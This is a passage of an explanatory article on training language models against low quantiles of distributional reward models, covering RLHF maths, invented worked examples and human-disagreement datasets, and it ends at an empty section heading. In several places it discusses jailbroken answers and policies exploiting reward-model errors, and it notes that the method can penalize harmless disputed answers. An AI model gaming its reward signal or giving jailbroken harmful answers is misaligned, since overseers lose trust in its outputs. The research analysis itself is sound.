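# Reported safety gains from optimizing language models against low-quantile predicted judgment

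## What it means to optimize a low quantile of predicted judgment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Normally the score is a single number. Some researchers instead predict a range of possible judgments for each answer and propose using the low end of that range as the training score. An answer that most people like but a few find harmful should then score lower than one that nobody minds much. They hope this will make it harder for users to get harmful answers from the language model.

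### From comparisons to a score

Before RLHF, a language model has already learned from large amounts of text and from example answers written by people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that more example answers are not enough because qualities such as harmlessness or tone rarely have one correct answer to write down, but people can fairly easily say which of two answers is better. So annotators see a prompt $x$ with two responses and pick the better one. A *reward model* $r(x,y)$ learns from these picks to score any response $y$. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number.

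The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects scores to picks. If $y_w$ is the response that the annotator chose and $y_l$ the other one, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. With a gap of one point, the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time, and with a gap of three points, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score of zero has no meaning by itself.

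The language model in training is the *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability for every response to a given prompt. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's responses. The right-hand term penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. Drift is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, which grows as the policy favours responses that were improbable under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

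The penalty is there because optimization can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, notes that the result can be gibberish with a high score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, describe the usual symptom, which is that the reward model's score diverges during training from that of a stronger "gold" reward model used as a proxy for human judgment. The objective has a known exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which scales each response's original probability up or down according to its score.

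### What a single score leaves out

People disagree about how good a response is, although all of this assumes that it has one true score. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between annotators on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons of chatbot answers from the AI company Anthropic. If half the judges find a response excellent and half find it appalling, a scalar reward model may give it the same middling score as a response that everyone finds mediocre.

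Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave the missing information a name. *Hidden context* is anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model does not see. Formally, a judge's utility is $u(y,z)$, where $y$ is the response and $z$ is the hidden part, drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}_z$. Leaving ties aside, the data then show only

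$$P(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_z}\big[\mathbf{1}\{u(y,z) > u(y',z)\}\big],$$

the share of contexts in which $y$ wins. The variable $z$ can be the identity of the judge, a passing lapse of attention, or the criterion that the judge was asked to apply. HH-RLHF contains the last of these by design. In half of its comparisons annotators chose the more helpful response, in the other half the more harmless one, and a reward model trained on the pooled data cannot tell which was which.

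Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant costs 80% of users 0.1 points each and gains the other 20% two points each. The average effect is a gain of 0.32, yet users would prefer the response without it in four of five comparisons. The paper proves that standard Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average probability of beating the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count, so the ranking does not reflect how much the losing side cared.

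### Predicting a distribution and reading off its low end

A *distributional reward model* outputs a distribution $p(r \mid x,y)$ over possible scores for a response. The simplest version, one of two that Siththaranjan and colleagues built, predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ and assumes a normal curve. It learns from the same pairwise picks, with a new formula for the chance that one response beats another:

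$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y) - \mu(y')}{\sqrt{\sigma(y)^2 + \sigma(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Their other version spreads probability over a fixed row of evenly spaced scores. Dorka's model learns from numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and predicts 19 points of the distribution directly. Wang and colleagues draw random samples from a diffusion model, the kind of network better known for generating images, so that the distribution can take any shape, including one with two humps.

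These choices matter most at the extremes. Dorka's model predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, so it has no 1% quantile. A normal curve always has one, but its value comes from the assumed shape and can be calculated even if no judgment that harsh was ever observed.

Once there is a distribution, training still needs one number per response. The ordinary choice is the mean, which is *risk-neutral*. There are several *risk-averse* choices, which give bad outcomes extra weight. Write $R$ for the uncertain score and $F$ for its cumulative distribution function. The $\tau$-quantile is

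$$q_\tau(R) = \inf\{r : F(r) \ge \tau\},$$

the score that a share $\tau$ of the distribution falls at or below. A *low quantile* takes a small $\tau$; Siththaranjan and colleagues use 0.01. A quantile ignores how bad things get beyond it. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, does not. It averages the whole tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid R \le q_\alpha(R)\big].$$

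The *risk level* $\alpha$ is the share of worst outcomes in the average. At $\alpha = 1$ CVaR is just the mean, and smaller values are more cautious. *Exponential utility*, which Dorka uses for training, keeps the entire distribution but weights low scores steeply:

$$U_\lambda(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda R}\big], \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

The formula $-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda R}]$ converts expected utility back to the scale of scores, giving the guaranteed score exactly as good as the gamble. For a normal distribution, this equals $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2/2$. Hahami and colleagues derive the same expression with $1/\beta$ in place of $\lambda$, which gives $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. For simplicity, they also use the drift penalty's $\beta$ to set the degree of caution.

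### Two answers, one flip

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model give a harmful answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of a prompt asking for a Wikipedia-style article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Their distributional reward model gave a higher mean to the jailbroken answer, which supplies the article, than to the safe answer, which declines, presumably because the jailbroken answer is more helpful. It also gave the jailbroken answer a wider spread, because that answer is helpful but harmful.

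The following numbers are invented to fit that pattern. The safe answer has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the jailbroken answer has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 1.2. Both distributions are normal.

| Summary of the predicted scores | Safe answer | Jailbroken answer | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.60 | jailbroken |
| 0.25-quantile | −0.34 | −0.21 | jailbroken |
| 0.10-quantile | −0.64 | −0.94 | safe |
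| 0.01-quantile | −1.16 | −2.19 | safe |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −0.88 | −1.51 | safe |
| Exponential utility with λ = 2, as a guaranteed score | −0.25 | −0.84 | safe |

In head-to-head comparisons the jailbroken answer would win about 68% of the time, since $\Phi(0.6/1.3) \approx 0.68$, and an ordinary reward model fitted to such data would rank it first. But the safe answer's 0.01-quantile is higher by about a point. The 1% point of a normal distribution lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which is about 2.8 points for the jailbroken answer (2.33 × 1.2) and 1.2 points for the safe one (2.33 × 0.5). That difference outweighs the jailbroken answer's 0.6-point lead in mean score.

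The ranking flips where the two quantiles are equal. Solving $0.5z = 0.6 + 1.2z$ gives $z \approx -0.857$, which is roughly the 0.20-quantile. Lower quantiles favour the safe answer. With CVaR, the ranking flips at a much higher risk level, about 0.46, because CVaR averages over the tail and so includes scores worse than the one at its edge. With exponential utility, it flips at $\lambda \approx 1$.

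Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and $\beta = 1$. By the exact solution above, training on the mean makes the jailbroken answer about 1.8 times as likely as the safe one, whereas training on the 0.01-quantile makes the safe answer about 2.8 times as likely as the jailbroken one.

The arithmetic does not depend on the jailbroken answer being harmful. A divisive joke with the same mean and spread would also score lower than the bland alternative.

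### Three spreads under one name

In papers on this subject, "risk", "uncertainty" and "reward distribution" can mean quite different things, depending on what varies. The formulas for quantiles and CVaR work on any distribution, so you can't tell from them which meaning is intended.

With *spread over judgments*, the response stays fixed and the judge or the criterion varies. This is the spread that hidden context creates. Siththaranjan and colleagues are explicit that it would remain even with unlimited data, because people would still disagree. Statisticians call such variation aleatoric. Optimizing its low end means putting $q_\tau$ in the place of $r$:

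$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[q_\tau(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The policy is then cautious about judges but still risk-neutral about its own responses, whose low quantiles it simply averages.

With *spread over outputs*, each response has a single score and the responses vary. A policy may answer the same prompt politely nine times and viciously the tenth. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, train on the worst-scoring part of what a policy generates. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write the objective out for each prompt:

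$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\big], \qquad Y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),$$

where $G$ is the ordinary score minus the drift penalty for that response. No distributional reward model is involved. A plain toxicity classifier will do.

Spread over a policy's outputs and spread over judgments of a given output can each occur without the other. A policy that always gives the same controversial answer has no spread over outputs but a wide spread over judgments. If a policy instead alternates between answers everyone loves and answers everyone hates, its outputs vary, but people agree about each one.

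Another kind of uncertainty is *reward-model uncertainty*, which comes from having limited data to train the reward model. The response and its true score are fixed, and only the estimate varies. Researchers usually measure this uncertainty by training several reward models from different random starting points and seeing how far apart their scores are. If the scores have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, a cautious score is $\bar r - c\,s$ for some chosen $c > 0$. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, calls this uncertainty epistemic and attributes it to limited preference data, so more data should reduce it.

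Papers do not use these labels consistently. Hahami and colleagues also write of a "distributional reward model", but they mean a distribution that comes from a set of reward models or from a Bayesian calculation. They list Dorka's quantile model as another way to get one, although Dorka states that the model is about aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty. It uses a set of value estimates to measure uncertainty from the system's limited knowledge, and repeated human annotations to measure disagreement between people.

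Chaudhary and colleagues' experiments on reducing toxicity concern the spread of a policy's outputs, whereas optimizing a low quantile of predicted judgment concerns the spread of judgments about a response. If training on a policy's worst outputs reduces toxicity, that is evidence that attention to the tail of its behaviour helps, but not that a reward model can predict which responses some people would find harmful, or that training a policy on such predictions makes it safer.

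### Three ways to measure a gain

The test that needs the least compute doesn't involve training a policy. Researchers take fixed pairs, each with a safe and a jailbroken response to the same prompt, and count how often the reward model scores the jailbroken one higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured their gains with this share, called the *pairwise jailbreak rate*. They expect that if a reward model ranks the jailbroken response first, a policy trained on it will give that response. This is reasonable, but a policy in training can move toward any response, not just the two in a pair, including responses whose low quantile the reward model badly overestimates.

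A second method trains a policy and scores its responses with the same reward model that supplied the training signal. Dorka used it to compare a policy trained on exponential utility with one trained on the mean, scoring both by the low quantiles that the reward model predicted. An improvement in these scores shows that the optimization worked, but it does not show that people would see fewer bad answers, because a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's errors would improve in the same way.

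The most informative approach uses an *independent judge*, either human raters or a model not used in training. Liu, Wu and colleagues report most of their results with the training scorer, but they also have a separate language model, Google's Gemma, rate the safety of responses from 0 to 10 so that the evaluation depends less on training. A separate model may be only partly independent, since two models that learned from similar text may miss the same problems. Liu, Wu and colleagues say that human evaluation would be a valuable further check.

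## Theory: when a low quantile favours the safe answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues argue in two steps. First, ordinary preference learning adds up how often an answer wins, so a harmful answer can come out ahead if enough judges looked only at helpfulness. Second, a distributional reward model should pick up the disagreement about such an answer, and the answer's low quantile should then fall below that of a refusal. A theorem supports the first step. The second holds only under conditions that the paper leaves to future work, and comparisons alone often can't show whether those conditions are met.

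### Ordinary training counts wins

For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of candidate responses, the *Borda count*, a response's average chance of beating the alternatives, is

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{A}} P(y \succ y').$$

The sum also compares each response with itself once, which counts as half a win. The theorem that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by this count assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

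The proof is short. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to every score is zero, which means that for each response

$$\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} P(y \succ y').$$

The left side is the number of wins that the reward model predicts for $y$, and the right side is the number $y$ actually gets, which is its Borda count times $|\mathcal{A}|$. All responses face the same opponents, so the left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for each of them. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation to the mathematician Zermelo, whose work preceded Bradley and Terry's.

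Siththaranjan and colleagues use an example with three responses to show how much this can differ from ranking by average utility. The last column is not in their original example.

| Response | Utility | Mean | Borda count | 0.01-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 in 60% of contexts, 0 in the rest | 6 | 0.57 | 0 |
| b | 3 in 90% of contexts, 1 in the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1 |
| c | always 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 |

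Response a beats each of the others 60% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time. In every pair, the majority prefers the response with the higher mean. But b has the highest Borda count, because its large win over c outweighs its narrow loss to a. Each of the three rules picks a different response.

No dangerous answer wins in this example, though. The Borda count already ranks the divisive response, a, below b. Halpern and colleagues say the rule generally favours broadly acceptable answers over polarizing ones. So ordinary training penalizes disputed answers to some extent.

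What it lacks is a sense of severity. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[F_z(u(y,z))\big],$$

where $F_z$ turns a score from judge $z$ into a percentile rank among all the candidates. No answer can rank below last place. Once a judge has put an answer there, it makes no difference to the Borda count whether the answer is slightly worse than the others or catastrophic. A harmful answer can make up for a last place among harmlessness judges with a first place among helpfulness judges.

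When the reward model is unrestricted, this failure requires judges to disagree. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the theorem to show that ordinary training of such a model ranks a pair correctly whenever all judges agree on it. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which a restricted model, whose scores all depend on the same parameters, ranks a pair incorrectly even though all judges agree on it.

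### Learning a spread from picks

The mean-and-variance model's formula for the chance of a win, given earlier, assumes that a judge's scores for two responses are independent draws from two normal distributions. The judge picks the first response when the difference between the draws is positive. This difference is also normal, with mean $\mu - \mu'$ and variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2$. The loss for a recorded pick is the negative logarithm of that pick's probability under the formula.

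The categorical model has ten possible scores, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and predicts a probability $p_i(y)$ for each. It also treats the two scores as independent draws. The chosen response wins if its draw is higher, and a tie counts as half a win:

$$-\log\Big[\sum_{i>j} p_i(y_w)\,p_j(y_l) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i(y_w)\,p_i(y_l)\Big].$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small bonus for spreading probability over the ten scores, which they found made training more stable.

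A model can learn a response's spread from picks that give only a winner, because responses are compared with different opponents. Suppose a response has mean 0 and its three opponents have means −1, 0 and 1 and standard deviation 0.5. If the response's standard deviation is also 0.5, it wins 92%, 50% and 8% of the time. If its standard deviation is 1.2, it wins 78%, 50% and 22% of the time. A wider spread produces more losses to weak opponents and more wins over strong ones. The comparison with the equal opponent gives no information about spread, since the response wins 50% of the time in both cases.

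If all responses had the same spread, every 0.01-quantile would lie the same distance below its mean, so the quantile and the mean would rank responses identically. When a harmful answer has a higher mean than the refusal, a normal model can rank the refusal higher by the 0.01-quantile only if it gives the harmful answer a wider spread.

### A tie, and what could break it

Suppose half the judges rate helpfulness and half rate harmlessness. A harmful answer scores +1 with the first group and −1 with the second, while a refusal scores −1 with the first and +1 with the second. The judges disagree equally about the two answers, since both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every quantile below the median is −1 for both. The two answers also tie under CVaR and exponential utility.

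So disagreement alone doesn't favour safety. The refusal wins only if the worst score harmlessness judges give the harmful answer is lower than the worst score helpfulness judges give the refusal. That seems plausible, but it compares scores across two groups of people, and no judge in the data makes that comparison.

Percentile ranks provide a common scale. In this example, which uses invented numbers, one harmful request has 100 candidate answers of four kinds. Answers that a judge considers equally good each get the average of their ranks.

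| Kind of answer | Number | Helpfulness rank | Harmlessness rank | Borda count | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| Safe partial help | 10 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.55 |
| Mildly harmful | 32 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Detailed and harmful | 8 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The detailed harmful answer beats the refusal by Borda count, 0.50 to 0.475, but clearly loses by worst rank. The argument depends on refusals sharing last place for helpfulness with half the pool, while very few answers are as harmful as the detailed one.

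Whether a rule based on worst ranks favours the safe answer depends on the pool of responses. With 8 refusals and 50 detailed harmful answers, the refusal's worst rank becomes 0.04 and the harmful answer's 0.25, so the harmful answer wins. The rule penalises whichever failure is rarer. Borda counts also depend on the pool. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two responses swap places when a third one's share of the sampled alternatives rises from 2% to 4%, and more data would not prevent this.

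A distributional model is trained on pairwise choices, not ranks. In the invented pool, safe partial help beats a refusal 75% of the time, because helpfulness judges prefer it and harmlessness judges choose at random. Every other pairing of two kinds of answer splits evenly. The mean-and-variance model therefore has to give partial help a higher mean than the refusal, even though the detailed harmful answer ties with both. It can come close to fitting those ties only by giving the harmful answer a very wide spread, which lowers that answer's low quantile and places it below the refusal.

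The mildly harmful answer has the same record, so it gets the same score. The model's predictions reflect the judges' disagreement about both answers, but not that one is more dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' pairwise jailbreak rates fell when they switched from the mean to the 0.01-quantile, so something broke the tie in favour of the safe answer on their data. The fall does not establish that harsher verdicts were the reason.

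### Different judgments, identical comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. In their example, one response is worth 0 to every judge. In one case, the other response is worth 3 to half the judges and −1 to the rest, so its mean utility is 1. In another case, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its mean is −1. The judges split evenly between the two responses in both cases.

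A low quantile happens to give the same order in both of those cases, but it is easy to build a case where it doesn't. The tie above can break either way without any judge changing their pick. If the harmlessness judges' verdict on the harmful answer drops from −1 to −3, the refusal wins. If the helpfulness judges' verdict on the refusal drops to −3 instead, the harmful answer wins.

Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild assumptions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine judges' scores that gives the same ranking for every set of scores consistent with the data. Ranking answers by their harshest judge, as a sufficiently low quantile does, can therefore give different rankings for the same data. In a Bradley-Terry model, for example, adding five points to all of one judge's scores leaves that judge's picks unchanged but can change which judge is harshest.

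It can even be impossible to tell from pairwise vote totals which answer is the compromise. In an appendix example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, two judges rank three answers b, a, c and c, a, b, so a is the compromise. If they instead rank them a, b, c and c, b, a, the compromise is b. Every pair splits one to one in both cases.

This ambiguity affects the categorical loss directly. Here are two sets of predictions for the invented pool. Where a cell has two scores, each has probability one half.

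| Kind of answer | First fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4/9 | 0 or 5/9 |
| Safe partial help | 4/9 or 5/9 | 1/9 or 6/9 |
| Harmful, mild or detailed | 0 or 1 | 3/9 |

Both fits reproduce every win rate in the pool exactly, so they have the same comparison loss. Ranked by the 0.01-quantile, the refusal wins in the first fit (4/9 against 0) and the harmful answer wins in the second (3/9 against 0). The choice between the fits therefore depends on something other than the picks, such as the bonus for spreading probability or the network's starting point. The mean-and-variance model leans toward the safe ranking here only because it assumes normal distributions.

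Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study that model's ambiguities. Adding a constant to all means, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves every predicted pick unchanged. Both changes are fairly harmless because they preserve the order of the quantiles, although stretching the scores has the same effect on a policy as weakening the drift penalty. The strong correlation that remained between the predicted mean and spread in their experiments is more worrying. If one were an exact linear function of the other, the low quantile would rank responses in the same order as the mean or in exactly the reverse order.

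Their remedy is to add two labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $t_1$ and a high threshold $t_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding them, the normal model gives

$$\sigma = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)},$$

and the mean follows. In the experiments the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. Each response had one underlying score, so the labels themselves contain no record of people disagreeing about it.

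The spread can also reflect different kinds of disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an even split in anonymous picks fits three situations equally well: judges choosing at random, two camps with firm opposing views, or judges who would have declined to choose if the form had let them. Asking the same judge twice separates the first two, because random choosers contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, whereas members of firm camps contradict only the other camp. An option to abstain reveals the third. The hidden-context framework counts even momentary lapses of attention as part of the spread, so a low quantile also penalizes answers that are merely hard to judge.

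Data of this kind are scarce. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a January 2024 dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per judge can be enough to identify the mix of judge types under certain structural assumptions. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis argue for collecting preferences over three responses instead of two.

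Both losses also ignore which judges hold which view. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, criticize distributional preference learning for this, but think it unimportant for single chatbot answers, whose risk depends only on their own distribution of scores. The omission can still distort training. Suppose every judge scores a second version of the harmful answer 0.1 points higher, so that its scores are +1.1 and −0.9 instead of +1 and −1. Every judge picks the second version. But a model with both distributions exactly right would predict a win rate of only 75%, because it draws the two scores independently and so sometimes compares one camp's score with the other's. To fit the unanimous picks, training has to move the two distributions apart or make them narrower, even though the judges are still just as divided over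 each answer.

### A 1% point that nobody observed

It would take hundreds of judgments of a single response to observe the harshest 1% of verdicts on it. Without them, the estimate of the 0.01-quantile depends on the shape assumed for the distribution. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the quantile is −2.33 for a normal distribution, −1.70 for a flat one, and −1 if half the judges give +1 and half give −1. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, it could be anywhere from −9.95 to about +0.1.

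With two equal camps of judges, the normal shape has a strange effect. If one camp gives a high score $h$ and the other a low score $l$, the mean is $(h+l)/2$ and the standard deviation $(h-l)/2$. The 0.01-quantile of a normal curve with these values is

$$\frac{h+l}{2} - 2.33\,\frac{h-l}{2} \approx 1.66\,l - 0.66\,h.$$

At any quantile below about 0.16, extra praise from the judges who like an answer lowers its score. Suppose the helpfulness judges in the tied example give the harmful answer +2 instead of +1. The worst verdicts are still equal at −1, but the normal model's quantile for the harmful answer falls from −2.33 to −2.99, and the refusal wins. This ranking is safe, but it arises because the helpfulness judges found the harmful answer more helpful. A harmless answer that half the judges love would lose points in the same way.

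The categorical model does not assume a bell curve, but Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues point out that it needs bins of the right size. By the definition of a quantile, it also gives a 0.01-quantile of zero to any response with at least 1% probability on the lowest of the ten scores. A mildly disputed answer and an appalling one can therefore tie, unless the implementation interpolates between scores.

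### Disputed answers that harm nobody

Neither loss contains information about harm, except through picks that some judges happened to base on harm. The low quantile gives an answer a lower score because part of its predicted distribution is low, whatever the reason.

The college admissions chatbot is a good test because Siththaranjan and colleagues use it to explain what is wrong with ordinary training. With the numbers given earlier, the 0.01-quantile is −0.1 for mentioning the Pell Grant and 0 for leaving it out. A chatbot optimized for that quantile therefore leaves it out, as an ordinarily trained one would, whereas ranking by the mean would keep it. Fitting a normal curve lowers the estimated quantile for mentioning the grant to about −1.6, largely because the grant's large benefit to some students widens the curve.

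Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three groups of users score summaries by length. The first group gives long summaries 4 points, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second reverses the scores for long and short, and the third gives medium summaries 1 point and the others 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 points, against 1 for medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest low quantile, though no group gives them more than 1 point. Borda count also favours medium summaries, but only by 50.2% to 49.9%.

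At the 0.01-quantile, any group that makes up more than 1% of the judges can hold down an answer's score by disliking it enough. This is useful when the group is the few people who recognize instructions for a weapon, but a group that objects to a political view or to a plain account of contraception can lower scores in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

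The method also misses harm that no judge notices. If a confident answer recommends a dangerous drug dose and everyone who reads it finds it helpful, the predicted judgments are high and vary little, so their low quantile is high too.

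## Human ratings: whether predicted spread matches real disagreement

Most preference datasets hold one judgment per comparison, so researchers can't check a predicted spread against them. A few collect several judgments of the same answers. Researchers can use these to see what people disagree about and whether reward models can predict the disagreement.

### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual ratings behind two datasets that had been public only in combined form. Four annotators compared each of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs of responses. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. A pair counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and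 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, is 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and categorized the causes of the divergence. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
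|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Factual and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The example of a safety dispute is a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one response lists some and the other says there are none. When both responses are refusals, the dispute is usually about tone or wording. Leaving aside factual errors that could hurt someone, only the "safety" and "complying against refusing" disputes might therefore involve a harmful answer. Together they make up at most 21% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 4% in HelpSteer2. These figures are rough, because when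 three of the researchers labelled the same 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

MultiPref's annotators also compared the responses on harmlessness alone. Wang and colleagues found that the annotators agreed completely on harmlessness for 87% of pairs, but took opposite sides on overall preference for 46%. In ordinary chat data, a wide spread therefore mostly reflects something other than harm. A reward model that predicted these disagreements perfectly would often give an answer a low bottom quantile because some people found it too long.

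That matters less if disputes about harm dominate on the prompts where harm is possible, and some evidence suggests they do. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict the probability of each score from 1 to 5. They applied it to answers from five leading language models on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and measured divisiveness by multiplying the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 involved a dispute over whether to comply or refuse. Such disputes were about ten times as common among these prompts as among HelpSteer2's diverging pairs.

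But such a dispute can widen the spread for the refusal as much as for the compliant answer, as in the tied example earlier. The request may also be harmless, as in one of the examples comparing compliance with refusal, where the user asks about designing a video game in which the player overthrows the US government.

### A hundred opinions of the same conversation

Four or five annotators are too few to show what the harshest few percent of people think. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected far more ratings for each item. The items were conversations of up to five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. A pool of 173 raters in India and the United States provided 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, and 123 US raters each judged all of another 350.

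Raters of the smaller set answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply. The questions covered harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". The researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 produced 36,400 ratings, of which just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

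A trust and safety expert labelled the same 350 conversations, and five others checked the labels. The expert chose "unsafe" when most raters chose "safe" in 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%. A second set of expert labels classed more than 40% of the conversations as benign and split the rest evenly between debatable, moderate and extreme.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found no clear effect of race or gender alone on safety ratings, but strong effects of the two combined. Women reported fewer safety risks than men among Asian raters, but more among White and South Asian raters. Older raters chose "unsafe" less often. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters agreed with each other most by one measure and White raters by two others.

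In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) investigated why people called a reply unsafe when the expert didn't. They fitted a short list of if-then rules to each rater's labels in the 350-conversation set and compared it with a list fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had misread the task and were marking replies unsafe because the *user* had been offensive. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't clearly cover either case.

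Rules fitted to whole groups also showed differences in standards. Millennials, unlike older raters, tended to object when the chatbot made friendly remarks about nature and Mount Everest to a user who believed the Earth is flat. College-educated raters objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, possibly because they took it for medical advice. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that group membership causes these views.

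Even in ratings that are entirely about safety, a wide spread reflects a mixture of danger, misreading, vague instructions and different standards. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere disagreement from error. The two are even harder to separate with fewer raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, points out that a two-to-one split may mean only that one annotator misread the post.

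### How well reward models predict disagreement

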